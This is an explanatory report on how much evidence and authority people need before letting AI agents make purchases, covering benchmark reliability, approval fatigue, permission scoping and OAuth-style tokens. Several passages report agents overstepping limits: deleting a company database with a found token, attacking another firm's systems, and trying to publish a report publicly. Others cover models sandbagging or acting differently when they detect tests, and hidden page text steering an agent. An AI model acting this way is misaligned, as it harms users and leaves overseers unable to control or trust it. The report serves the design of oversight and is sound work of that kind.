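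Newer models have only slightly narrowed the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one, τ-bench, that simulates airline customer service. Accuracy rose much faster than the paper's overall measure of reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The most common rule violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount, although the latest models broke fewer rules overall. The paper used only one agent set-up for each benchmark, so a better-designed agent might do better.

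The difference between usual and dependable success is easier to see on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50% horizon was at least about 16 hours. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the model's 80% horizon was only about four hours.

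Neither figure reaches the 86% that Maria needs, let alone 99.9%. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Extending that curve, and treating the estimates of 16 and four hours as exact, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95% reliability and about one minute at 99.9%. This is only a rough illustration because, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, there are no data at 95% or 99%. Even the 50% estimates are uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

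### Why a clean record proves less than the formula suggests

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the job the agent will later do. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Maria's job differs in each respect. No program can settle whether the maintenance plan exceeded her instructions. The job also involved a second agent, her budget was the main constraint, and accepting the wrong offer cost her money.

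An agent may do much worse in real use than in tests. Naam examined figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates implied that AI could handle tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, at that success rate. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because a benchmark task's length is based on the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert may finish it up to ten times faster. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very fast progress, and none of these figures concern shopping, but they still give a reason to expect an agent to do worse in Maria's kitchen than in a test.

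Benchmarks also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, including wrong answers in the scoring key. Testers can tolerate a few such mistakes when the threshold is 14%, but if the scoring key is wrong for even 1% of tasks, the test cannot establish a failure rate of 0.1%.

The trials are also far from independent. In the OSWorld tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of single runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have succeeded in all three runs on about 35% of tasks. It actually did so on 61%, because it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. Under a standard statistical model for such clustering, twenty runs of one task provide about as much evidence about performance on other tasks as one or two runs of different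 tasks would. If an agent bought the same boiler from the same website twenty times without error, that would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would handle a different installer's contract.

The same clustering appears in newer models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analytical work in several stages and includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts at a task, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. Because copies of a model share such weaknesses, a supplier that pools the records of a thousand customers has much less than a thousand times the evidence that one customer's records provide. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when many people delegate to too few kinds of agent, failures become correlated and can spread.

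Evidence also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. After an incident in July 2026 in which its agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If the result is right, the older model's record would be a very poor guide to how the newer one behaves. An update can also make a model worse. Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at telling which of their answers on the general assistant tasks were correct.

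The 0% result is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. With 100 independent trials, the rule of three would allow a true rate of up to about 3%, which is acceptable for boilers but thirty times too high for house deposits. The result also comes from the company that sells the model.

Random trials can miss failures that someone could deliberately exploit. An agent that mishandles one contract wording in a thousand would probably pass a hundred random trials, but an installer who discovered that wording could put it in every contract. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to harmless rewording of the same request, which suggests that such wordings exist. They did not test deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page, so their results don't show how an agent would handle a dishonest seller.

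### When a model can recognise a test

Models may also behave differently during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from ordinary use. In every model, a simple classifier trained on that activity could partly separate the two kinds of prompt, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This accuracy is modest, and a difference in internal activity does not necessarily change a model's behavior.

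*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses eight experiments on 37 openly available models to examine separately whether a model detects a test, whether detection changes its behaviour on safety questions, and whether it is merely responding to the format of the prompt. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which some models deliberately underperformed on evaluations of abilities they still had.

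More trials do not help with this problem. If an agent declines unwanted extras only when the shop looks artificial, 3,000 clean trials in an artificial shop don't show how it will behave in a real one. Testers can make the shop more realistic, but they can't easily prove that they have removed every clue that it is artificial. Nobody has shown that current agents shop more carefully when tested, but the research makes it unsafe to assume that they don't.

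### When mistakes are easy to catch and undo

Maria needs less evidence if she can limit the cost of a failure. Suppose a check catches a share *d* of failures in time, and undoing each of them costs *c*. The average cost of a failure is then *dc* + (1 − *d*)*L*, which replaces *L* in the decision rule. The table applies this to both jobs, assuming undoing a failure costs $50 and the check is free.

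| Job | Failures caught in time | Average cost of a failure | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | None | $600 | 14% | 20 |
| Boiler | Half | $325 | 24% | 12 |
| Boiler | All | $50 | 67% | 3 |
| House deposit | None | $99,900 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| House deposit | 99% | About $1,050 | 9% | 33 |

A check that catches 99% of wrong payments reduces the trials needed for the deposit from about 3,000 to 33. But showing that it catches 99% takes about 300 planted mistakes with none missed, by the rule of three. Testing the check may still be easier than testing the agent, for example if the check only compares an account number with one the solicitor has confirmed by phone. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it might miss whatever the first copy missed. A tired person might also miss mistakes, as Anthropic's testers showed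 when most of them approved a dangerous command.

Checking also takes effort. If reading the installer's terms takes $40 worth of Maria's time, the acceptable failure rate in the third row drops from 67% to 40%, because the job now saves her only $60. If reading the terms took more than $100 worth of her time, she would be better off not delegating.

Both conditions have to hold. A right to cancel doesn't help Maria if she discovers the plan after the cancellation period ends, and she gains little from spotting a wrong payment immediately if the bank can't recall it. This is also why Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which whoever delegates a job keeps dividing it until someone can verify the outcome of each part, before delegating any of it. Maria could let the agent collect quotes and draft an acceptance, which she can inspect and discard, but send the acceptance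 herself.

Agents also tend to do badly at jobs that are hard to check. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at software because a program can verify the result and errors appear quickly, which gives good feedback for training. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. The same pattern appears in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, although progress on some other tasks remained exponential. When an agent buys a boiler for Maria, its price comparison is easy to check, but its judgment about whether a contract suits her is much harder.

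### Starting small instead of testing first

Maria might skip the tests and give the agent a little authority, then more as it does well. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. The principal caps the value of transactions and requires oversight for an agent with little track record, then relaxes both as the agent's reputation improves. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could similarly require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to regular use.

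Testing an agent on real purchases under a spending cap has advantages over a laboratory test. The tasks don't have to imitate real ones, and the cap limits the damage. If Maria allows purchases of up to $20 each, with no further charges, twenty error-free purchases give her the same 14% bound as twenty independent trials, and she can lose at most $400. She also avoids the expense of laboratory testing. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that repeated trials of complex tasks can be expensive and that the tasks have to represent what the agent will actually meet.

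But for the deposit, she would need about 3,000 clean payments. At one a week, that would take 58 years, and the supplier will change the model many times before then. A company making 1,000 purchases a day would reach that number in three days, but its purchases would probably be so similar that they would count as far fewer independent trials.

A good record on small jobs may also be poor evidence of how an agent will handle large ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a $20 purchase rarely involves anything as complex as a two-year maintenance plan. An operator could also exploit this deliberately by running an honest service until customers raise their limits and then taking commissions on expensive contracts. If Maria doesn't notice a failure, she will also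 count it as a success and see it as a reason to raise the limit.

Giving an agent authority gradually can replace proving its reliability in advance for something like office supplies, where purchases are frequent, large orders resemble small ones, and a wrong delivery is obvious and easy to return. It works less well for buying a boiler. It hardly works at all for acts that can't be tried on a small scale or can't be undone. For example, a tenant cannot sign 5% of a lease, and a hospital cannot take back a medical record that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

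The cap must also cover everything the user might later owe. A payment system enforcing Maria's $3,000 limit would have let the installer's $2,800 charge through, because the maintenance plan was in the terms and not in the charge. Even if she had started the agent with a $20 limit, it could have accepted a free trial that turned into a paid subscription.

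## Stating what the agent may do

Maria has to limit what the agent may agree to as well as what it may pay, and one sentence is rarely enough for that.

### From a sentence to a scope

A full scope lists the actions the agent may take, the resources it may use (accounts, data and tools), the amounts, the parties it may deal with, how long the authority lasts, and the side effects it must avoid. Maria's instruction covered two of these six.

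| Part of the scope | What Maria told the agent | What she might have added |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Have the boiler replaced | Ask for quotes and book a survey. Accept an offer only after I approve it. |
| Resources | Nothing | Use one card, my address and photos of the boiler, but not my email account. |
| Amounts | At most $3,000 | Count everything I will owe under the agreement, including tax and monthly charges. |
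| Parties | Nothing | Use licensed local installers. Another agent may search but may not accept offers. |
| Duration | Nothing | This authority ends on Friday. |
| Side effects to avoid | Nothing | No subscriptions, loans or automatic renewals. Don't tell installers my limit. |

She set a limit of "at most $3,000" but didn't say what it covers. If it covers the price of the boiler and its installation, the $2,800 offer is within the limit. If it covers everything she pays in the first year, the offer comes to $3,100, and over the full two years it comes to $3,400. She also didn't tell the agent whether the second agent's fee counts toward the limit.

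A cap on Maria's total payments would not be enough. After the first $2,800, the monthly charges would bring her to the $3,000 cap in the eighth month. The payment system would refuse the ninth charge, but the maintenance contract would still be running and Maria would be in arrears. The limit therefore has to apply when the agent accepts the offer, not when the payments fall due.

She also has to decide which steps need fresh approval. Good candidates are steps that commit her to something, that she can't easily undo, or that rest on a guess about what she meant. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found similar preferences among 203 programmers who use agents. In their survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The most common reason for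 stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% cited risky commands. The sample was not representative, but the answers suggest that users worry at least as much about misread instructions as about dangerous acts.

### Why some gaps always remain

Suppose Maria had written everything in the right-hand column, and an installer offers a boiler for $2,950 with no maintenance plan but with a ten-year warranty that lapses unless the boiler is serviced every year. She would owe only $2,950 under the agreement, but she would have to keep paying for servicing or lose the warranty. The agent would have to ask her before accepting, but it would still be unclear from her longer instruction whether the offer is within her limits.

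Economists call an agreement incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in some circumstances. Nearly all agreements are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and writing down every unlikely case isn't worth the effort. Human agreements still work because culture and law supply many of the missing terms. For example, an installer who agrees to replace a boiler knows he shouldn't leave the old one in the hallway, even without a clause about it.

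An instruction to an AI agent has the same kind of gaps, but the agent may fill them differently. It may have learned from thousands of web pages that sensible householders buy maintenance plans. If the installer's page describes the plan as "recommended", the agent may give that more weight than Maria would. It also may not know that she plans to move next year. A property manager could make the same mistakes, but he is more likely to know which of his guesses would surprise her.

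A designer can instead give the agent a strict default for anything the user's instructions don't cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one for its programming agent. A separate model checks the agent's actions and is told to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The checking model should block this because the user never identified that job.

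Under this default, the maintenance plan would be unauthorised. Taken literally, the default would also make the choice of installer unauthorised, although Maria delegated that choice on purpose. The default works only if something can distinguish choices that are part of the job from additions to it, which again takes judgement.

### Turning plain language into access rules

Maria is unlikely to write her limits in a form that software can enforce. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes using a language model to translate them. The paper distinguishes task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits what it may use. Software handles resource limits better because it can list the resources. A rule that makes a folder read-only is easy to state and enforce, whereas "draft a financial report" could involve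 almost any sequence of steps.

In one example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. A model turns this into an access-control rule, a formal statement of who may do what to which resource. The rule lists the projectAlpha directories and denies access to a folder named "financials2023". The user reads the rule, corrects it if necessary and approves it, and ordinary software enforces it. Even if someone tricks the agent, the software still blocks access to the folder.

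South and colleagues also describe how this can fail:

- The user may miss a subtle error, especially in a long set of rules.
- An attacker may plant text that leads the model to write a broader rule than the user intended.
- Rules go out of date. A rule that names "financials2023", for example, may not cover the next year's folder.
- Sometimes a website or another agent has to enforce the rule, so the protection is only as good as that party.

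Maria's review can catch a mistranslation, but it will not reveal a limit she never thought to state. A model might turn her sentence into a rule that allows payments to heating installers up to a total of $3,000. She would compare the rule with what she wrote, see the same number and approve it. The rule would be a faithful translation, but the agent could still accept the maintenance plan.

South and colleagues left testing of the translation to future work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) has since measured a related step. Yan's system lets people set rules for consequences such as spending money or deleting something, and a language model decides which of an agent's tools have those consequences. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model's main label matched that of human annotators for 90% of the tools, and its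 full set of labels matched theirs for 69%.

Yan then simulated a rule that the agent must never take a given kind of action. The system failed to block 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model assigned high confidence to most of its wrong labels. When run repeatedly, the model also labelled five of ten difficult tools inconsistently. The error rate may be lower in ordinary use because the test deliberately included ambiguous tools, but tools with deceptive descriptions, which the test did not include, could raise it.

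The system also classifies a tool by what it can do in general, not by how the agent is using it. It could therefore recognise that a tool accepts offers, but not that this offer includes two years of maintenance.

### Fixed rules, a model's judgement, or both

Fixed rules are predictable, and a person can inspect them. But they can only cover things ordinary software can recognise, such as an amount, a website or a date. A model can apply a limit like "no extras I wouldn't want" to a contract it has never seen, though it may misread the contract or the limit. South and colleagues conclude that limits interpreted by a model are not reliable enough to use alone. They recommend relying primarily on fixed limits on resources and adding plain-language limits on tasks as guidance.

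Anthropic's programming agent combines the two differently. Fixed rules let it read files and search without asking. It can also edit files within the current project, since the user can review those changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the checking model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

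In Anthropic's tests, the checking model blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

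The checking model looked better in a later test, where it blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in its study of paid testers. The testers had refused far fewer. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the planted commands were dangerous no matter who asked for them. A $25 maintenance plan is harmless in itself, so the only question is whether Maria agreed to it, and the model did worst at judging whether a user had agreed.

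A model that can only add restrictions therefore doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as one that can grant permission. Suppose fixed rules cap Maria's card and stop the agent from accepting any offer without her approval, while a model reads the terms and flags recurring charges. If the model misses the charges, Maria can still notice them before she approves the offer. But if the model can approve offers on her behalf, the same mistake commits her to $3,400.

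### How often the agent should ask

An agent that never asks for approval may do something consequential that its user would have refused. The students whose agent sent an email without a preview all objected. But if an agent asks about everything, people stop reading its requests.

Let *q* be the probability that Maria would refuse a proposed action if she understood it, *d* the probability that she notices the problem when asked, and *L* what the action would cost her. If answering takes attention worth *a*, asking pays on average when

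*q* × *d* × *L* > *a*.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an offer hides the $600 plan. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Maria caught bad offers at the same rates, asking her about this one would save $10.20 on average early in a session and $3 after 50 requests. Fifty questions about trivial matters would therefore take up her time and remove most of the protection that the important question offered. The dollar figures are only illustrative, because the testers were checking commands, not contracts.

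In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to check requests less, so the checks may be weakest where people delegate most.

Awareness of the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone won't make people review more closely, though it doesn't mean that awareness makes them careless.

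Some users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its programming agent started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributed 80 partly to users who had approved everything in advance and 31 to requests that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

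A long record of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time. If Maria's agent learned her preferences from her past approvals, some of those approvals might reflect tiredness rather than what she wanted.

In *Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo warn about this problem, which they call "consent fatigue." They compare it to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one just to make the requests stop. They argue that reflexive approval undermines the accountability that human review is supposed to provide. The record would show that Maria consented to the plan even if she had never read the request. Fisher and Galluzzo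 base their warning on experience with login systems, not on new measurements of agents, but it fits the measurements above.

### Better requests, and what people do with them

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to make approval less tiring. An agent can ask once about a whole plan, show exactly what would change, or use an automated check to decide which actions are risky enough to ask about. The paper found that only the last approach was claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and that no product used it. Anthropic's checking model now does something similar. NIST mentions a version of the first approach, "flight plans" that a user approves before the agent starts.

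People seem to scrutinise plans more than single actions, since users of Anthropic's agent rejected its plans far more often than its individual requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. For Maria, this suggests that the agent should ask for her approval once, just before acceptance, and show her the $2,800 price, the monthly charge and the $3,400 total.

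Even a clear request may not stop an agent from doing more than the user wants. Yan asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

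| | User decides every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved unrequested $12 travel insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but participants approved them 46% of the time.

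Like Maria's maintenance plan, the travel insurance is a modest extra that nobody asked for but a sensible person might want. Participants with their own rules saw the request to approve it only if they had chosen "ask" for spending, which could have skewed the result. But 31 of the 35 had chosen "ask", and even if the other four had all refused the insurance, the approval rate would still have been 54%.

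The study has other weaknesses. Yan assigned some of the later participants directly to the group that wrote rules, and the difference between that group and the one with model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. No participant risked their own money. Approving the insurance was also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who understands the offer may decide to buy it. Informed approval from Maria would have extended the agent's authority to cover the maintenance plan, but a log of clicks can't show whether an approval was informed or reflexive.

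### Least privilege when the steps are unknown

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. Following it requires listing those permissions in advance. This is tedious but possible for a payroll program. But Maria's agent may need only a search engine, or it may turn out to need her calendar, the photos on her phone and a building permit, depending on what the installers ask for.

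In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that NIST issued for public comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its necessary actions "might not be fully predictable", but they offer no answer. The proposed project would begin with agents inside organisations, where one body controls both the agent and the systems it uses, so it would not at first cover households like Maria's.

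Each approach brings back an earlier problem. If Maria grants every permission the agent might need, most will be excessive. If she grants very few and adds others on request, she will get many requests and start approving them without reading them. She could let a model grant permissions as needed, but would then depend on its judgement of what she had consented to. NIST points to a technical standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets an agent ask for a narrow permission for one step. Each grant can then be smaller, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it.

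Refusing a permission may not stop the agent from pursuing the same end by other means. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for another route, which is often useful but can feel like overreach when the user objected to the aim and not just the method. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, but the checking model blocked it. If Maria's card declined a $3,200 payment, her agent might accept the installer's offer of credit, using only valid permissions but leaving her owing more than before.

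Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. An installer needs Maria's address and may need to know which mornings she is free. If an agent shared her whole calendar along with the address, he would also learn when the house is empty.

Acceptance is especially hard to restrict because the same click can agree to any terms. A permission to "accept offers under $3,000" covers both a plain installation and one with a maintenance plan. Maria could limit the permission to a specific document that she has read, so that the permission lapses if the installer changes a word. The agent would then have very little excess authority, but Maria would have to do the reading she hoped to delegate. Signed payment mandates use a similar idea for purchases.

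## Proving the agent's authority to a third party

The installer has never met Maria and hasn't seen her instructions. A program has sent him a message accepting his $2,800 offer in her name. Before he orders a boiler, he needs evidence that she allowed the program to accept it.

Maria could give the agent her password and let it log in as her. NIST says this has quickly become common, with both personal and work accounts. The installer's records would then show only Maria, and nobody could tell from them whether she or the agent had accepted. The agent could also do anything else the password allows. The usual alternative is a token, a short piece of data that one system signs and another can check.

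### One request from sign-in to acceptance

Websites use two standards for much of this. OAuth 2.0 handles authorization, which means what a program may do. It lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, as when someone allows a scheduling app to read her calendar. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds authentication, a standard way for one system to send another the identity of the person who has signed in.

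Suppose the installer's booking system accepts tokens from Maria's identity provider, the company that handles her sign-ins. In simplified form, the request would go like this:

1. The agent sends Maria to the provider's sign-in page, along with a description of the permission it wants.
2. Maria signs in, reads that the agent wants to accept one offer of up to $3,000 from this installer, and approves.
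3. The provider sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for a token. The agent never sees her password.
4. The agent sends its acceptance to the booking system with the token attached.
5. The booking system checks the token and either records the acceptance or refuses it.

| Part of the token | What it contains here | What the booking system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | Maria's identity provider | Does the installer accept this provider, and is the signature genuine? |
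| Subject | Maria | Whose authority does the agent claim? |
| Actor | Maria's agent | Which software is making the request? |
| Audience | The installer's booking system | Did the provider issue the token for this system or for another? |
| Expiry | 10:15 today | Is the token still valid? |
| Scope | Accept one offer, up to $3,000 | Does the request fall within this limit? |

The provider signs the token with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. If the agent changed $3,000 to $30,000, the signature would no longer match. The "actor" part, which comes from a 2020 extension to OAuth, identifies the agent separately from the person it works for.

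In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), technology executive Vinay Thakker recommends giving an agent its own identity whenever it does a task for one person, and including that person's identity in each request. The agent can then do only what both of them are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

At 10:05 the agent accepts the $2,800 offer. The booking system records a sale because the signature is genuine, the audience matches, the token has ten minutes left, and the price is below the $3,000 limit. The system has worked correctly, but Maria has ended up with a maintenance plan.

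A better scope might have capped the total Maria would owe. The installer's booking system should then have added the $600 for maintenance and refused the booking. But he controls that system and loses a sale if it adds correctly, so this kind of token protects Maria from him less well than it protects him from impostors.

The example also assumes an arrangement that a local installer is unlikely to have. The company that issues a calendar token often runs the calendar too, so it knows what "read" means. Maria has no account with the installer, so he would have to decide which identity providers to accept, and his software and theirs would need the same definition of "accept an offer".

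### A token in the wrong hands

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which means a system will accept it from whoever presents it. NIST points out that such tokens don't prove identity. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may find them.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database this way in April 2026. A coding agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's data. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote in a public post that PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't known it could also delete data.

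The token was genuine and permitted deletion, so the hosting company's system carried out the request. But the agent lacked authority, because nobody at PocketOS had asked it to delete the database or use that token. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also used working credentials they had found, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

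The deletion at PocketOS would have failed if the token had covered only web addresses. A token that expired after 15 minutes would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. NIST says the technology for short-lived, narrow tokens that work with only one service already exists.

Another OAuth extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), makes a copied token harder to use. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the provider writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent uses its private key to sign a new statement that includes the time and the address it is contacting. The receiving system checks that the signature comes from the key pair identified by the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token can't produce this signature unless they also obtain the private key.

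Thakker would go further and keep credentials away from the agent altogether. A separate program, called a proxy, can attach a short-lived credential as each request leaves. He warns that this can go wrong too:

- If the proxy attaches credentials to any request the agent makes, an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to steal them.
- If it uses one shared credential, every agent looks the same in the logs.
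- If it runs on the same machine as the agent, the secret has only moved.

The first mistake creates what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers. Neither short expiry nor a proxy prevents this. If an installer hid text in his web page that led Maria's agent to choose his most expensive boiler, the agent would present a valid token that nobody had stolen.

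### Separate tokens for Maria, the agent and the delegation

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens so that a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the permission the agent needs.

The first token is an ordinary OpenID Connect token that identifies Maria. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which refers to the other two, sets out the scope and carries a cryptographic signature linking it to Maria. The installer's system would check that all three are valid and that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent. If someone attached Maria's delegation token to a different agent, the reference wouldn't match. A thief who copied all three tokens could still present them together, so the design also needs something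 like DPoP.

Keeping the tokens separate lets Maria withdraw the agent's authority without closing her account, and lets the agent keep its identity while it does other jobs. It also lets her give an assistant one credential for work and another for private life, so that a service can stop the assistant from using work documents to fill in a personal form.

South and colleagues give a medical example of why a service needs information about an agent's limits. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials, and the portal treats it as if it had a doctor's abilities. One patient's file includes a video, but the agent can only read text. It suggests a diagnosis with a standard warning that it may not have used all the information, and the doctor overlooks the warning. If the agent's token had described this limit, the portal could have sent the video to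 a person for review.

Only Maria's agent sees the limits she writes in an instruction, but the installer can also see limits written in a token. This helps him avoid accepting an order she never allowed, but it weakens her bargaining position when the price is still open. An installer who reads "up to $3,000" has little reason to offer the job for $2,500. The agent could negotiate first and ask for a token only once it had a price, or the token could name that exact price. Either way, Maria has to be available at the end of the negotiation, which she may have hoped to avoid.

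### Credentials that Maria carries herself

The identity provider is central to all of this, but W3C Verifiable Credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, reduce its role. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, signs a set of statements and gives them to Maria, who keeps them in a wallet app. She or her agent then shows them to the installer, whose software checks the signature without contacting the issuer.

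Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, compares such a credential to a sealed letter of authority. She says a service can check it without an internet connection, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The European Union is testing this approach under its digital identity framework.

| | OAuth and OpenID Connect | Verifiable Credentials |
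|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The identity provider usually learns which services Maria signs in to. | The issuer need not learn where she uses the credential, and some formats let her reveal only part of it. |
| Central control | A provider that closes her account can cut off her agent at every service that relies on it. | Maria holds the credential, but the issuer may revoke it and the installer still chooses which issuers to trust. |
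| Ease of adoption | Many websites already support it, and developers know it well. | Maria needs a wallet, and the installer needs software that can check what is in it. |

The privacy advantage depends on how the credential is designed. If Maria's agent shows five installers a credential with the same serial number, they can compare records and learn that she is collecting quotes. More advanced cryptography can prevent this, and can also prove that $2,800 is within a signed limit without revealing the limit, which would solve her bargaining problem. But it is harder to deploy than an ordinary signature.

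An offline check also can't show that Maria cancelled the authority this morning. A service that needs the latest status can keep its own record of who may act for whom or query an official register. Online services can use Finland's register, Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, to check in real time whether someone may represent another person or an organisation. The register's operator then learns of every check, so Maria gives up some privacy to get up-to-date answers.

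SpruceID has an interest in the comparison because it builds credential software and wallets. Its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), sent to NIST, draws on that experience and objects that agents currently rely heavily on OAuth procedures in which a person has to approve each interaction. Some products work this way, but OAuth doesn't require it. A provider can give an agent a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new tokens without asking the user again. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is itself a long-lived secret, so using one brings back some of the earlier risk.

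The two approaches can also work together. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has OAuth-based standards for issuing and presenting verifiable credentials. Maria could use an ordinary sign-in for the booking system and a signed credential for the $3,000 limit.

### Signed orders for payments

Payments need more specific proof than sign-ins, because a bank wants to know that the customer agreed to a particular purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to provide this proof. Under the protocol, the user cryptographically signs statements about a purchase, called "mandates".

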